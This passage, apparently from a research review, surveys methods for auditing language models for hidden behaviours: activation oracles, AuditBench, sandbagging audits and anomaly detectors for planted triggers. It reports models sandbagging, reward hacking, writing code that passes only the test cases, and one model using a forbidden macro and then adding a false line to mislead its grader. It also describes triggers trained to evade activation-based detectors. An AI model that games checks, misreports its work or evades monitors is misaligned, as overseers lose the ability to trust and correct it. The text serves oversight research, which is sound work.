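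Verbalisers can also develop blind spots. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of the model Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained an activation oracle on each copy's activations, and another on the activations of the original model. An oracle trained on a particular copy might be expected to read that copy best, but it did worst:

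| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for copies trained only on the secret-word task, where they learned to give hints. When the copies had learned to refuse instead, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

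A simple probe on the oracle's own hidden states could still identify the word far more often than the 20 per cent expected by chance, so the information had not been lost. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 restored much of its ability to name the word. When Bersia and Gaintseva tested a copy that was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave a high probability to "moon" and a low one to "leaf".

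They do not establish why this happens. Perhaps the hidden word influenced every activation the oracle was trained on, so it never helped distinguish one correct answer from another and the oracle learned to ignore it.

Probes cannot fully replace an oracle, because a probe chooses from a list of known words, which an investigator would not normally have. Probes on the secret-keeping copies themselves were almost perfect, but they were trained and tested on activations from the same copies, so they may have learned to recognise each copy instead of the word it was hiding.

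### Audits with and without internal access

In a full audit, the investigator does not know what kind of behaviour to look for. *AuditBench* contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the success rates:

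| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The first three tools need no access to activations. Without the helper model, they were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well.

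Whether internal access helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received only light training against confessing. For these models, tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models trained more thoroughly against confessing, the same tools lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points.

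In one easy case, a model was quietly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this out in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with prefilling. But evidence from the activations did not always lead to the right conclusion. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

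Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the test does not measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a normal model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could tell models that sandbag, or hide an ability during a test, from models that do not. One team trained two models to sandbag and three to perform normally but behave oddly in other ways, for example by overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models by studying transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception.

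The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three of the other models as sandbaggers. Labelling every model a sandbagger would have got two right. The probes pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but they also responded to unusual behaviour in the models that were not sandbagging, and the team did not know how far to trust the probes.

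In a second round, the investigators could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance. However, it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement alone was not proof of it. With so few models and one team of investigators, the exercise cannot give reliable error rates, but it shows that harmless quirks can easily cause false alarms.

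Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an audit in which internal access did help. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. Haiku had learned about the flaws from invented research documents and exploited them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. To succeed, an AI agent had to discover that Haiku knew its habits exploited these flaws.

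Agents with an NLA sometimes worked this out without seeing any of the training data, but only in about 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. Agents that could search the original training documents often found the invented research almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no added benefit. Results also depended on the layer, as NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned the model's individual habits but not the reward model that explained them.

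### Measuring how unusual an activation is

Anomaly detectors take a different approach. They compare a new activation with activations from trusted inputs, on which the model is known to behave normally, and raise an alarm if the difference is large. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the new hidden state, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance of the hidden states over the trusted inputs. For a single activation, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a value of 5 has a distance of 4.

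The measure also detects unusual combinations of activations. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they normally rise and fall together. The distance is about 2.1 if both rise by 2, but about 8.9 if one rises by 2 and the other falls by 2, although neither value is unusual on its own.

dSPM uses the same idea when it divides each estimate by the standard deviation that noise alone would produce. But it scales an estimate of activity that nobody has observed, whereas the Mahalanobis distance scales activations that software has read directly. dSPM also scales each location separately, so it would treat the two cases in the example as equally unusual. In return, it gives a map with a value for every location, while the Mahalanobis distance gives a single number for the whole hidden state.

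The distance D adjusts for each neuron's normal variation, so it does not depend on the neuron's arbitrary scale, which distorts minimum-norm estimates in a network. But the covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate. For a hidden state of 5,000 numbers, it has about 12.5 million distinct entries, and it cannot be inverted if there are fewer than 5,000 trusted examples. Researchers then have to regularise it or use fewer dimensions. *DUP* (2025), a method for removing planted triggers, calculates the distance at several selected layers and combines the results, because some layers are too noisy to be useful.

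### Detection rates and false alarms

Researchers often evaluate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous input a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one list, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one from another, such as Bob. They trained anomaly detectors on easy questions with names from the first list, as examples of normal behaviour, and tested the detectors on harder questions with new names from both lists.

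For Llama 3.1 8B, the detectors' average AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.97 on five kinds of arithmetic. It was only 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging sentiment, even though the model had learned the faulty rule for both. Across all tasks, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.74 for Llama and 0.82 for Mistral 7B. No detector worked well for every model and task.

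Some earlier successes may have depended on the names. When the researchers used only the names Alice and Bob, the Mahalanobis detector usually scored higher, probably because it was reacting to an unfamiliar name instead of the faulty reasoning. Ordinary changes in the input can also hide an anomaly. In one set of science questions, almost all the trusted answers were "true" and almost all the test answers were "false", and the detectors for Mistral averaged 0.52, barely better than chance.

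Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared the Mahalanobis distance with a detector of their own that does not examine activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how these affect its loss, a measure of prediction error, on the new input and on trusted ones. If the same mechanism produces both outputs, the losses should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that the model is doing something different. These are the AUROC scores:

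| Planted trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag in the prompt (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| A trigger trained to leave activations looking normal | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The Mahalanobis distance worked for an obvious tag but performed close to chance when the model had to infer the user's job. The new method did well in every case. But the researchers had disguised the last trigger only from detectors that read activations, so the result does not show how well the new method would work on a model trained to evade it. The new method also needs much more computation, and Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a less compute-intensive detector has already flagged.

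A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when anomalies are rare. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the detector's threshold so that it flags, for example, 5 per cent of trusted inputs. Suppose one input in 10,000 contains a trigger and the detector catches every one. In a million inputs, it would flag those 100 and about 50,000 normal ones, so only about one alarm in 500 would be correct.

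Detectors of this kind also depend on clean trusted inputs. If a model pursues a hidden aim on every input, the detector's baseline for normal activity will include that aim. EEG baseline recordings have the same problem with activity that never stops.

Even a correct alarm identifies only the input, not which part of the network is responsible or what that part does. Keenan and colleagues could distinguish two triggers planted in the same model, because inputs with the same trigger formed a cluster, but their method did not show how either trigger worked. They expect researchers to investigate flagged cases with other tools.

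### Inspecting released models

Anthropic has used NLAs to examine several of its Claude models before release. Nobody planted a secret in these models, so there is no known answer to check the descriptions against.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an example from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers asked the model to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this explanation.

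In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro during training despite instructions not to, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The NLA described the line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader. Bazzani and Mossing mention a similar finding for Claude Opus 4.8, which appeared to consider a grader when neither the prompt nor its answer referred to one.

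The NLA's descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and flagged the response if any description referred to being tested. This method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary conversations (4 per cent) in the programming tool Claude Code, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 sets of test questions. In 7 of those 10 sets, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

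The rule would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of responses if each description had even a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly mentioning a test. It can also miss real cases. In a scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion, because the 50 tokens often did not cover the relevant passage.

The researchers had no known correct answers to check the measurements against, so they tested whether the measurements changed as expected. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate of flagged responses or left it unchanged. Altering the model's activations to strengthen or weaken its representation of being tested changed the rate in the expected direction. These results support using the rate to compare tests, but a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model assigns a 20 per cent probability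 to being tested.

The researchers also tested a description by editing it. They gave Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number but revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always chose an even number. They then edited the NLA's description to state that even numbers would be penalised, and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the activations. After this change, the model chose odd numbers more often than after a random change. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description alone, because it shows that the activity described affects the answer.

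Individual claims from the NLA still need caution, because it often invents details about the text the model has read, such as naming a historical source that the text does not mention. Its claims are more reliable when they describe broad themes rather than specific details, or when they recur at several tokens. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, because they had no equivalent way to check claims about what the model was planning or suspected.

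### Planted and natural anomalies

A planted anomaly can be unrealistically easy to find. Cywiński and colleagues first trained the secret-word and gender models only on data related to the secret. This left such strong traces in the activations that full-access techniques seemed far better at finding the secret word than they later proved to be. When the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, the advantage largely disappeared. A secret that develops over long and varied training may be spread more widely through the network and be even harder to find.

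The method used to train a behaviour into a model can matter as much for detection as the behaviour does. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across the tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that develops a hidden aim by accident.

Some planted anomalies may be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their sandbagging models to underperform, so the models did not need to write out a plan that investigators could read. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal them in its written reasoning. But it might also detect attempts to expose it and adapt, which Taylor's models were not trained to do.

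Keenan and colleagues argue that a planted trigger must rely mostly on changes to the weights that barely affect normal behaviour, since ordinary testing would otherwise expose it. This separation from normal behaviour lets the weight-changing detector find the trigger. The detector might miss a harmful tendency that grew out of normal behaviour, because the two could share the same mechanisms.

The audit of Opus 4.6 documented a natural anomaly in which early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five such conversations and found that the NLA's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user brought up vodka, the first plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which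 someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. The NLA helped to explain the fault, but the researchers didn't need it to detect the fault because the unexpected Russian was visible in the output.
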